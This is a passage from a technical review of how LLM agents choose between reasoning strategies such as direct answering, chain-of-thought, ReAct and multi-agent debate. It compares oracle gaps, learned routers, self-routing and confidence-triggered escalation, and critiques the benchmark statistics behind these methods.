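Luck accounts for about 41% of the oracle gap on MATH500 and 12–14% on the other two benchmarks. These shares are probably low, partly because the temperature was only 0.2, which makes a model's responses unusually consistent. The highest of 11 estimated success rates also tends to be an overestimate, which raises the figures in the "perfect choice" column and reduces the share attributed to luck.

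Much of the 32-point gain from perfect choice on GPQA Diamond may come from consistent guessing. If 11 models each picked one of a question's four options at random and gave that answer in all 30 responses, at least one model would be right every time on 96% of the questions. The formula would count that model as reliable on the question, but a router could not use the question to work out which model to pick.

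In September 2026, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban tested the effect of noise directly in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model five times on the same problems, changing only the random seed. Each version then answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times. They measured the share of problems that a version answered correctly at least 10% of the time (at least two of 16 answers). Picking the best version for each problem in hindsight raised this share by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version.

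They then estimated how large a gap noise alone would produce. For each problem, they pooled the 80 results and randomly split them into five groups of 16. This kept the difficulty of each problem but erased any real difference between the versions. Across 2,000 shuffles, the average gap was 0.096, about 85% of the observed gap of 0.113. In 7.4% of shuffles, the gap was at least as large as the observed one, so the observed gap could be noise. When they chose a version using eight responses per problem and scored it on the other eight, the gap fell to 0.020.

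The test can't rule out a small real gain, because it detected a true gap of about 0.05 in only half of the simulations. The researchers also found real specialists when they trained versions more heavily on two different datasets. The gap between those versions was 0.054, compared with 0.032 from shuffling, and none of the 2,000 shuffles produced a gap that large.

Neither study tested ReAct, debate or any other choice of strategy. Five versions that differ only in their random seed are unlikely to specialise, so the 85% figure is close to a worst case. ReAct and direct answering differ far more, since only ReAct can search. The shuffling test would work just as well on strategies.

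### Twenty-one routers, nearly one score

A stable difference between options is useful only if a router can predict it. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods of choosing among models, using five benchmarks and pools of 9 to 112 models. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the hindsight oracle.

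One of the simplest methods was consistently among the best. For each new question, it finds the most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. More elaborate routers often made different choices, but their extra successes and failures nearly cancelled out. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers disagreed on as many as 70% of questions, but the typical difference in accuracy was about 0.3 points.

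Lu and colleagues suggest that routers learn which models are strong overall but very little about which model will get a particular question right. The errors fit this explanation. Questions that only a few models could answer made up 9–43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53–81% of the routers' shortfall. On these questions, the routers kept picking the generally strong models even when a weaker one answered correctly.

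The researchers increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to read the questions, and trained that network specifically for routing. Together these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, leaving it 13 points below the oracle.

Noise explains little of this gap. The team collected ten responses per question from each of nine models and counted a model as correct only if most of its responses were. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of its lead over the best router. This doesn't contradict the geometry result, because nine models from different developers differ much more than five copies of one model. But removing luck from the oracle's score isn't enough to show what a router could gain, because most of the remaining lead may come from stable differences between models that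 can't be predicted from the question alone.

### The gain a router can learn

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, make this distinction precise. Between the hindsight oracle and the gain of an actual router, they define the best gain possible from a given signal, meaning whatever the router can see before anyone answers. Written for strategies, with $z$ as the signal, the highest accuracy that any router could reach is

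$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_s \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(i,s) \mid z\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The router averages each strategy's chance of success over all the tasks it can't distinguish, then picks the strategy with the highest average. In the invented example above, a router that can distinguish type A from type B reaches 85%. If it can't, it chooses ReAct for every task and gets 70%.

When the signal has only a few possible values, researchers can estimate this limit directly. Suppose a router's only signal is which benchmark a task comes from. In Zhou and colleagues' results for GPT-5, using the best strategy for each benchmark would have solved 509 of the 761 tasks, compared with 470 for using ReAct on every task. That is a gain of 5.1 points, less than half of GPT-5's 12.4-point oracle gap. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the best strategies are picked after the scores are known. Any further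 gain would require distinguishing between tasks within the same benchmark.

Results for choosing among models are similar. Shihab and colleagues cite scores from LLMRouterBench, a test with 33 models and 21 datasets. The best single model averaged 68.0% and the best router 71.9%. Choosing the best model in hindsight scored 73.1% when done for each dataset and 91.6% when done for each question. The router therefore achieved most of the gain available from choosing by dataset, but only about a sixth of the gain available from choosing by question.

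Shihab and colleagues ran their own experiment with eight small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and deterministic decoding. The strongest router used the question to predict each model's chance of answering correctly.

| Benchmark | Oracle gap (points) | Best router's gain (points) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 28.0 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
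| GSM8K | 20.0 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 30.7 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

These gains are very small for benchmarks of 200 to 300 questions. On GSM8K, 1.5 points is three questions. The researchers calculated confidence intervals that account for picking the best of 11 policies, and every interval for the gain included zero. But the upper limits were 12 to 21 points, so the data don't rule out a large gain either. There is stronger evidence that none of the 11 policies closed the whole oracle gap on any benchmark.

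### From models to strategies

The mathematics carries over to strategies unchanged, but the sizes of the gains may not. There are reasons to expect both larger and smaller gains:

- **Tools make some differences easy to predict.** A question about last month's news plainly calls for search, so a router can learn to send it to ReAct. Choosing between two general-purpose models rarely comes with such an obvious clue.
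- **Strategies on one model share its knowledge.** If the model has a fact wrong, direct answering, CoT and debate without tools will probably all repeat the error. This leaves less to gain from choosing among them.
- **Agent runs vary more.** A long run has many points at which it can go wrong, and GPT-4o's results on τ-bench suggest that many tasks succeed on some runs and fail on others. Luck is largest on exactly these tasks, so it may make up more of the gap for agents than for models answering short questions.

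The first point suggests that choosing well mostly means recognising when a task needs outside information, a long calculation or a test to check against. Routers that are given only the question may be unable to make finer distinctions, such as which of two similar arithmetic problems would benefit from self-critique. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers evidence from a partial attempt, which for an agent would mean starting the task before choosing a strategy.

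### A sound measurement

Measuring the real gain requires repeated runs of every strategy on every task, but repetition alone doesn't remove the bias. Suppose six strategies all succeed 60% of the time and each gets five runs per task. The highest of the six observed success rates on a task will average 86% because of noise alone. Scoring the chosen strategy on fresh runs brings the average back to 60%.

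A developer or researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the scoring.** Formatting faults can look like differences in strength.
2. **Split the runs.** For each task, choose a strategy using half of the runs and score it on the other half. Choose the best fixed strategy on the first half too. The difference estimates how much better choices for these particular tasks could do.
3. **Compare with noise.** Shuffle the results among strategies within each task, as in the geometry study, and see how large a gap remains. A simpler check is to run the best fixed strategy as many times as there are strategies and count any success. If that matches the hindsight oracle, the gap is no evidence that variety helps.
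4. **Split the tasks.** Train the router on one set of tasks and test it on another. Only this step measures what a router gains on tasks it hasn't seen.

The second and fourth steps measure different things. Splitting the runs removes luck, but the chooser still sees results from the task it is choosing for, which a deployed router can't do. Chen's data show how much the results can differ. On 100 held-out MATH500 questions, a perfect choice among the 11 models would have scored 85.0%, the best fixed model scored 80.0%, and a simple trained router scored 79.7%.

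The main obstacle is cost. Zhou and colleagues planned 18,264 runs to try each combination once, so trying each one ten times would take more than 180,000 runs, many with several model calls. But a small number of repeats may not be enough. In simulations by Cakiroglu and colleagues, raising the number of responses from 16 to 64 increased the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 from 50% to 90%. A developer with a limited budget could compare just two or three clearly different strategies, such as direct answering and ReAct, on tasks from the intended application.

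## Can an agent pick the right strategy before it starts?

Yes, but choosing in advance has usually added only a few percentage points of accuracy over the best fixed strategy. It has been more useful for cutting costs. A developer can write rules, train a router, let the model choose, or try several strategies on sample tasks and keep the best one.

### Two questions and a rule

The two questions that Jia and colleagues ask about a task, whether it needs deliberation and whether it needs outside information, can serve as a simple rule. Applied to the strategies compared here, they give four cases:

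| | The model has the information | The model lacks the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Little deliberation** | Direct answering | One search, then an answer |
| **More deliberation** | Built-in thinking or CoT | ReAct |

The Tarnsey ferry question needs both, so the rule picks ReAct.

A program needs a more exact version of each question. Jia and colleagues write it as a score for the task $x$,

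$$\Phi(x) = \sum_i \omega_i \, g_i(x),$$

which the program compares with a threshold. The features $g_i$ might be how complex the task looks or how confident the model is, and the weights $\omega_i$ set how much each feature counts. A developer can choose the weights by hand or fit them to data.

Hand-written rules take almost no compute to run and are easy to inspect, but they only work if the developer can spot useful clues in advance. Confidence is a risky clue because an overconfident model will skip searches it needs and an underconfident one will search too often. Some methods measure confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, so the model has to make several attempts before the real one begins.

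Even a crude rule can do fairly well. Suppose an agent uses ReAct for HotpotQA, GAIA and SEAL, which mostly require several facts or recent news, and answers everything else directly. The scores that Zhou and colleagues published for each benchmark show how this rule would have done on their 761 tasks:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strategy | 61.8% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
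| Two-way rule | 63.5% | 60.1% | 52.6% | 30.0% | 51.5% |

The gain of 1.4 points is optimistic because the rule was written after seeing the scores. It is also sensitive to the choice of rule. A plausible rule that also used ReAct for the short factual questions in Natural Questions would cut the average to 50.8%, because models often answered those questions better from memory.

### Training a router

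A learned router finds its own clues. In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou and colleagues built one for each model as follows:

1. **Run everything.** They ran all six strategies on 532 training tasks.
2. **Label each task with the cheapest success.** If several strategies solved a task, the label was the one that used the fewest tokens. They dropped tasks that no strategy solved, which left 300–400 examples per model.
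3. **Turn the text into numbers.** An embedding model converted each task into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that tasks with similar meanings got similar lists. The best version added 22 simple features, such as the task's length, whether it contained code, and which benchmark it came from.
4. **Train a classifier.** The best version used logistic regression, which gives each strategy $s$ a weight vector $w_s$ and a constant $b_s$, and estimates the probability that $s$ is the right label for a task with numbers $x$ as
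$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_s \cdot x + b_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{w_r \cdot x + b_r}}.$$
5. **Run only the predicted strategy.** A new task needs one call to the embedding model and a quick calculation before the agent starts.

If the ferry question were a training task, direct answering and CoT would fail. ReAct would succeed, and so might self-critique with a search tool, but self-critique would use more compute, so the label would be ReAct.

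Labelling each task with the cheapest strategy that solved it makes the router economical, but the labels can mislead because each strategy ran only once per task. A lucky direct answer gets the label "direct" even if ReAct would be right far more often. The label also omits which other strategies would have worked. If direct answering and CoT both solve a task, choosing CoT does almost no harm, yet it counts as an error when the classifier is trained. A router could avoid this by predicting each strategy's chance of success and weighing it against the cost. ThinkSwitcher, a router of this kind described by Jia and colleagues, predicts the success rates of short and long reasoning and picks long reasoning only if its predicted rate is higher by a set margin.

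The labels also explain much of the router's behavior. It sent 65.9% of tasks to direct answering with GPT-5 and 47.2% with Qwen3-30B. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models need less structure. But if direct answering is the cheapest strategy, every task it solves is labeled "direct", so a model that solves more tasks directly will produce more of these labels, whether or not structure would help it.

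### How much did the router gain?

Zhou and colleagues tested the routers on 229 further tasks from the same ten benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 47.6 |
| Best fixed strategy | 62.4 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 32.8 | 50.3 |
| Router, simple features only | 62.4 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 37.1 | 52.1 |
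| Router, text and simple features | 64.2 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Hindsight oracle | 72.9 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

The best router beat the best fixed strategy by 2.8 points on average. It led by four tasks with GPT-5 and nine with Qwen3-Max, but had no lead with Qwen3-30B.

This 2.8-point gain could be chance. If two methods get different results on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. If they differ on a fifth of the 229 tasks, that is 3.0 points for one model. Averaging over four models would halve it to 1.5 points if their results were independent, but all four attempted the same tasks, so the true standard error is probably higher. The gain is therefore less than two standard errors.

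About half of the average gain comes from Gemini, where the evidence is weakest. Gemini's 61.0% doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 229, which suggests that some runs were missing. Its low ReAct scores in mathematics look like the result of a formatting fault. A router can gain points just by learning to avoid strategies whose answers the scoring program misreads.

Zhou and colleagues' main router recovered 2.8 of the 18.6 points between the best fixed strategy and the oracle, or 15%. This is consistent with the low limits found for routers that choose among models. The paper's higher figure, up to 37% of the oracle gap, is measured from direct answering and comes from a different router, which did best on Gemini.

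The reduction in tokens is more convincing. With GPT-5, the router used about 7,000 tokens per task, half as many as always using ReAct and twice as many as always answering directly. Its accuracy matched or slightly beat ReAct's. It solved nine more of the 229 tasks than direct answering did, using about 90,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved.

Training the router also requires running all six strategies on each training task. With GPT-5, that takes about 88,000 tokens per task, or 47 million for the whole training set. If the router saves 7,000 tokens per task compared with ReAct, it would take about 6,700 tasks to make up for the tokens used in training. A developer with fewer tasks than that would do better to test two or three strategies on a smaller sample.

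### Will a router work on new kinds of task?

The *Select-then-Solve* router was never tested on an unfamiliar benchmark. Simple features alone, including the benchmark's name, produced 1.8 of its 2.8 points, and Zhou and colleagues say that routers using these features effectively pick one strategy per benchmark. A task's text can also reveal its benchmark, since each benchmark has its own style. The router may therefore have learned to recognise ten kinds of task, and an agent in use will encounter others.

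Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, tested transfer directly. For each question, their router, ARC, picks one of nine workflows (such as a single call, a vote or a loop of evaluation and revision), switches tools on or off, sets token budgets, and assembles instructions from a library of prompt fragments. This gives 41,904 valid configurations before counting the prompts, far too many to try on every training task as Zhou and colleagues did. ARC instead trains a small network to make the choices and leaves the language model unchanged. The network first learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer minus a penalty for each model call. In a final round of training, it learns to imitate the correct attempts with the highest rewards.

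With Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC averaged 72.4% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the same model with tools and a similar budget. Most of that 31-point gain probably has little to do with choosing a good configuration for each question. The baseline scored 37.8% on GSM8K, but when Pushkin and colleagues gave the same model just the problem, it scored 88.6%, the same as ARC. GEPA, a prompt-optimisation method that doesn't choose a configuration for each question, averaged 70.0% on the three benchmarks, 2.4 points behind ARC.

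ARC's results on interactive tasks are more promising, though success rates are still very low. On τ-bench's airline tasks, ARC raised the success rate from 9.0% to 18.0% and the rate of succeeding three times in a row from 1.5% to 6.5%.

Transfer depended on the kind of task. A router trained on GSM8K scored 63.0% on DROP, a set of reading questions that often need arithmetic, compared with 63.9% for one trained on DROP itself. But a router trained on HotpotQA scored 2% on GAIA, the same as the baseline, while one trained on GAIA scored 6%. HotpotQA and GAIA had the most similar embeddings of any pair tested, but they need different tools. Taparia and colleagues conclude that shared tools and workflows matter more for transfer than similar wording. Relying on embeddings can therefore mislead a router, because tasks that look alike may need different strategies.

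Taparia and colleagues attribute fewer than 10% of ARC's errors to a poor configuration and most of the rest to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. The true share could be higher, since a different workflow or tool might have prevented some of the reasoning and knowledge errors.

A router's options also have to differ in practice. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) routes among direct answering, a standard prompt that allows explanation, and CoT. Some models think by default, so for the direct option it uses prompt wording and also starts the response with an empty, closed thinking section. The model then goes straight to the answer.

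### Letting the model choose

Self-routing needs no training data. The program describes the strategies to the model and asks it to pick one for the task. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the same 229 tasks. The table shows, in per cent, how often three of the models picked each strategy and how accurate the results were.

| Model | Direct | CoT | ReAct | Other | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
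| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 0.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 21.4 | 10.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.0 | 6.1 | 27.5 |

Gemini solved three more tasks than it did with direct answering, a negligible difference. Qwen3-Max scored 7.4 points lower than with direct answering. Zhou and colleagues say that Qwen3-30B also fell below its direct baseline, but their table shows it 2.6 points above. Qwen3-30B still scored 5.3 points below its best fixed strategy.

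Zhou and colleagues blame the two Qwen models' overuse of ReAct, which the models often chose for questions they could have answered from memory. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReAct was the best fixed strategy for both models across the full set of tasks. Qwen3-Max also chose ReCode for 21.8% of tasks, although ReCode had scored only 8% on GAIA and 2% on SEAL with that model.

The paper reports contradictory results for GPT-5. In the main text, self-routing scores 67.1% with GPT-5, higher than the learned router's 64.2%, and averages 48.4% over the four models. In the appendix, self-routing scores 60.3% with GPT-5, the same as direct answering, and averages 46.7%. Each average matches its own GPT-5 figure, so the discrepancy is more than a single misprint. The paper also gives two figures for how often GPT-5 picked direct answering: 65.1% of tasks in a table and 100% in a figure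 caption. Picking it every time would produce the 60.3% score, so the paper may combine results from two versions of the experiment.

This discrepancy makes the GPT-5 result poor evidence for or against self-routing. If 67.1% is right, a strong model without any examples can choose better than a trained router, and the paper's claim that self-routing always trailed the router is false. If 60.3% is right, self-routing gained nothing. The higher figure looks doubtful because it would mean about 15 more successes than direct answering. Based on the benchmark averages, using ReAct for all of the roughly 30 GAIA and SEAL questions in the test set would add only about eight successes. The 67.1% figure also doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 229.

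Taparia and colleagues tested a weaker model, Qwen 2.5 7B. When it configured its own agent, it averaged 41.9% on the reasoning benchmarks, against 41.1% for the baseline, and did slightly worse than the baseline on tool use. Neither study shows how well the strongest current models would choose.

### Teaching a model to choose

Developers can also train a model to make the choice itself, which Jia and colleagues call implicit selection. The model might learn from examples of both short and long reasoning, or from rewards that favour correct answers and penalise long ones. Claude's adaptive thinking behaves similarly in use. Most of the methods that Jia and colleagues review teach a model either when to think or when to use a tool, but not both.

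The idea of a model choosing its own strategy goes back at least to early 2024. *Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) gave models a list of reasoning techniques, such as breaking a problem into parts, and a few unlabelled examples of a task. The model selected useful techniques, reworded them for the task, and arranged them into a plan that it followed on every question of that type. This took three extra calls per type of task and none per question. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75% with CoT to 81% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, but only from 71% to 73% on mathematics problems. The largest gain, from 52% to 85%, was on a task about working out what to do from other people's mental states.

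Later that year, *SMART* (Liu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to choose a strategy for each question. The options were CoT, splitting the problem into simpler ones, and writing a program. If the first attempt failed, the model tried another strategy, and training then taught it to start with whichever had worked. Gemma 7B scored 55.6% on GSM8K, up from 40.4% with its best fixed strategy.

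Much of that gain came from Gemma getting better at mathematics in general. After the same training, it scored 49.7% when it always used CoT, so choosing a strategy added at most about 6 points. Even that is an overestimate, because the comparison should have been with always writing programs, which was Gemma's best strategy before training and improved the most during it. On two other sets of mathematics problems, *SMART* changed the scores of three models by between −0.8 and +2.9 points.

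### A trial on sample tasks

When an agent will do many tasks of the same kind, a developer can test several strategies on a sample and use the best one for the rest. This doesn't adapt to each task, but it needs no router and relies on measured results. In *Strategist*, Lu and colleagues chose their baseline this way. For each benchmark, they used whichever of 108 combinations of strategy, model size and thinking mode did best on up to 100 training questions. This baseline averaged 74.0% on fresh test questions across 30 benchmarks.

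GPT-6 then tried to improve on this baseline by writing new strategies, in ten rounds of five candidates. In each round, it looked through a library of earlier strategies, wrote new programs or adapted old ones, and ran them. It could read the full transcripts for one set of questions but saw only average scores for a second. A third set, hidden from GPT-6, determined the final choice. Every new program went into the library with notes on where it had worked, and by the end of the 30 searches the library held 1,865 programs.

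One of these strategies combines rules and trials. On BIG-Bench Hard, a 0.6-billion-parameter model first judges whether a short program could compute the answer. If so, the task goes to an agent that can run code. Otherwise, it goes to self-consistency. This method scored 85.0%, compared with 86.0% for the baseline, at 55% of the baseline's cost.

On the hidden questions, the chosen strategies beat the baseline by 4.3 points on average. On fresh test questions, the lead was only 0.7 points. The main reason is a selection effect, the same one that makes the best of several strategies look too good after a few runs of each. If $a_s$ is a strategy's true accuracy and $\hat{a}_s$ its measured accuracy, then

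$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_s \hat{a}_s\bigr] \geq \max_s a_s.$$

Suppose ten strategies are all 75% accurate and a developer tests each on 100 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will average nearly 82%, but the winner will still be 75% accurate on new questions. Real strategies tend to fail on the same questions, so the best score overstates accuracy by less.

On the algebra problems in AQuA-RAT, for example, the chosen strategy scored 90.0% on the hidden questions used to choose it, while the baseline scored 85.0%. On the test questions, the chosen strategy scored 87.0% and the baseline 86.5%. Lu and colleagues base their main results on fresh questions, so the effect doesn't inflate them, but a developer who quotes the score used to choose a strategy will usually overstate how well it performs.

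A larger sample reduces the problem. If two strategies get different results on a fifth of tasks, the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ formula gives a standard error of about 4.5 points with 100 tasks. It takes about 320 tasks for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. Comparing fewer strategies also helps, since each extra one is another chance for a lucky score.

The more important result in *Strategist* is a 39% reduction in cost at about the same accuracy. *Strategist* counts 24 of 30 benchmarks as wins, but accuracy rose by more than two points on only seven of them. The search takes roughly 20,000 runs per benchmark. If a candidate costs about as much per question as the baseline, the savings would cover the search only after about 50,000 questions.

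Reusing the library is much cheaper. On ten new benchmarks, the system retrieved five earlier strategies, tried them on up to 300 sample questions, and kept one. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.4%, but two benchmarks accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain. On one of them, BoolQ, the chosen strategy cost 32 times as much as the baseline, which was a single cheap call.

Lu and colleagues also ran some of the strategies unchanged on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The strategies cut total costs by 35% and 40% respectively and usually raised accuracy, though some of the accuracy lead on GPT-5 came from the baselines' malformed answers. On the three GPT-5 benchmarks where accuracy was within about two points of the baseline, the strategies cost 5–163% more. There is still little evidence that a strategy chosen for one model will be the best choice for another.

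The trial itself seems essential. When GPT-6 had to write a strategy from a task description and sample questions, with no library and one round, three of ten attempts crashed. The other seven averaged 56.2%, compared with 78.5% for the full system on the same benchmarks. Writing a strategy is harder than picking one from a list, and some of the loss may come from untested code. Even so, a developer who lets a strong model propose a strategy should run it on sample tasks before relying on it.

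## Can an agent change strategy after it has started?

An agent can start with a strategy that uses little compute and switch to a heavier one if the first attempt looks doubtful or gets stuck. In published tests, this uses far less compute than running the heavier strategy on every task, and accuracy usually stays about the same or rises slightly. The main weakness is that this approach misses mistakes the model makes confidently.

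A first attempt provides information that the question alone doesn't: the probability the model assigned to its answer, whether several samples agree, whether a tool returned an error, and whether the agent is making progress. This information helps distinguish tasks that look the same to a router, so it can raise the best achievable accuracy and cannot lower it. However, the agent has to spend compute on the attempt first.

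### ReAct's two fallback rules

Yao and colleagues included two rules of this kind in the original ReAct experiments in 2022:

- **From ReAct to self-consistency:** if ReAct gives no answer within its step limit, the program takes a vote among CoT samples.
- **From self-consistency to ReAct:** if the most common of $n$ sampled answers gets fewer than $n/2$ votes, the program runs ReAct. With 21 samples, that means ten votes or fewer.

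The table gives PaLM-540B's scores in per cent.

| Strategy | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency alone (21 samples) | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Both combinations beat both single strategies, by up to 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 3.7 on FEVER. They matched the accuracy of a vote among 21 samples using only three to five.

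Switching under the first rule loses little, because a ReAct run that reaches the step limit has almost always failed. But the rule doesn't detect wrong answers given before the limit. The second rule treats a split vote as a sign that the model doesn't know the relevant fact, which is when a search should help most.

### What escalation costs

Suppose a first attempt costs 1 unit, a debate costs 6, and 25% of tasks escalate to a debate. Every task pays for the first attempt and a quarter also pay for the debate, so the average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5 units. Debating every task would cost 6. In general, if a share $e$ of tasks escalates from a strategy that costs $c_1$ to one that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

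$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

This is cheaper than using the second strategy throughout if $e < 1 - c_1/c_2$, which is 83% in this example.

Accuracy can change only on the tasks that escalate. If debate raises accuracy on those from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy rises by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. At an extra 1.5 units per task, each additional correct answer takes 60 units. Escalating to more samples and a vote is also worth testing, since debate rarely beats a vote on the same budget.

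### Debating only when in doubt

The simplest trigger for changing strategy is the model's own confidence. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025), one model answers first, and its confidence score is the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. If those probabilities aren't available, the model outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1 instead. If the score is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise two more agents answer, and all three revise once after reading one another's answers and confidence scores. The researchers considered thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and chose the one that best balanced accuracy against the number of debates skipped.

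The table shows accuracy on 229 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several unstated steps.

| Model | One answer | Vote among 9 | Always debate (6 calls) | Selective debate | Average calls, selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 1.07 |
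| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 2.64 |

The savings are clear, but the evidence that selective debate improves accuracy is weak. Each debate adds five calls, so an average of 1.07 calls per question means that Llama 3.3 70B used debate on only about three questions. It got five more questions right than with a single answer, so some of the gain must come from something else, such as a difference in the first prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, removing debate from the method reduced the number of correct answers by just one.

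Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) object in *iMAD* that wrong answers often come with high confidence and that choosing a threshold requires labelled examples of the task. In their method, the model gives its reasoning, argues for a different answer, and rates its confidence in each. This resembles self-critique, but it is mainly meant to reveal doubt, so it can be useful even if the model can't fix its own mistakes. A program extracts 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability. A small neural network combines these with the confidence rating into a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.7 starts a debate. The researchers trained the network on two datasets that they didn't use for testing.

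The table gives accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with tokens per question in brackets. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CoT answer | 76.6% (653) | 86.8% (764) | 71.3% (618) |
| Vote among 5 | 77.3% (3,482) | 88.2% (3,772) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Always debate | 81.9% (4,034) | 89.5% (3,348) | 76.4% (3,446) |
| Eo and colleagues' method, threshold 0.8 | 79.2% (1,161) | 88.3% (901) | 72.6% (812) |
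| iMAD | 82.0% (1,300) | 89.2% (1,010) | 84.8% (1,025) |

On MedQA and MMLU, iMAD roughly matched debating every question, with less than a third of the tokens. On GSM8K it did much better, because debating every question would have corrected 19.1% of all answers but changed 14.0% from right to wrong, while iMAD's debates corrected 16.2% and changed only 2.7% from right to wrong.

The GSM8K gain may not carry over to other settings, because the starting score of 71.3% is suspiciously low. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, measured 88.4% for the same model on altered versions of these problems. Fan and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, which may have cut some first answers short. Unfinished answers would be easy for a classifier to spot and for a debate to repair.

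LASE, a method from Yoa and colleagues, measures the model's confidence only on the tokens of the final answer. It escalates if the least likely of these tokens falls below a set probability, or if the model spread its probability too widely over the alternatives. First, a critic critiques the solution and the original model revises it. If the revised answer still looks doubtful, a helper offers hints, and after that an "expert" can step in, but none of them may give the answer.

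On MATH500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% with ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote among seven answers and 87.2% with LASE. LASE used about 1,100 tokens per question, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for debate. Its lead over the vote is four questions out of 500, so the main benefit is again that it uses fewer tokens.

With GPT-4.1-mini, LASE scored 74.2% on MATH500, just 1.2 points above a single answer. These scores are hard to trust because the model did better on a set of only the hardest problems (79.8%) than on MATH500's mix of difficulties (73.0%). The prompt required a plain number, so the scoring program may have marked correct answers in other forms as wrong.

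Raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 had little effect on accuracy, which rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. It doubled the share of GPT-4.1-mini's answers that were escalated, from 21.4% to 42.8%, and increased tokens per question from 1,800 to 3,100.

### Confident mistakes escape

Confidence is a useful but imperfect signal. Yoa and colleagues grouped 2,000 MATH500 answers by the probability of the least likely token in the final answer. When that probability was below 0.50, 50.9% of answers were correct, compared with 85.5% when it was at least 0.99. Scoring faults may account for some of the most confident answers that were marked wrong.

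In the cost example above, suppose the 75% of tasks that don't escalate are 90% correct. Confident mistakes then make up 7.5% of all tasks, so accuracy can't exceed 92.5% even if debate gets every escalated task right.

Agreement between models misses mistakes in the same way. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, ask two different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, and accept the answer if they agree. If they don't, the two debate, and if that fails, more agents vote. The results on MMLU were:

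| How the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models agreed at once | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| The debate reached agreement | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| A wider vote decided | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

The two models agreed on a wrong answer for about 6.3% of all questions (7.8% of the 80.1%). These shared errors made up nearly half of the system's mistakes, and none of them triggered a debate.

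Forcing a debate on the agreed answers doubled average token use from 1,977 to 3,951 but barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 86.30% to 86.36%. Yoa and colleagues suggest this is because a model confident in flawed reasoning tends to resist criticism, and helpers built on the same model often miss the same errors. Using different models reduces this problem, since accuracy fell to 82.8% when they replaced the mixed pair with similar agents.

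If every sample relied on the old census, neither a confidence threshold nor a split vote would trigger a search on the Tarnsey ferry question. A developer who knows that a type of task depends on current facts should require a search from the start. For other tasks, the developer can estimate how many mistakes get through by checking a random sample of the answers the agent didn't escalate.

### Errors and stalls during a run

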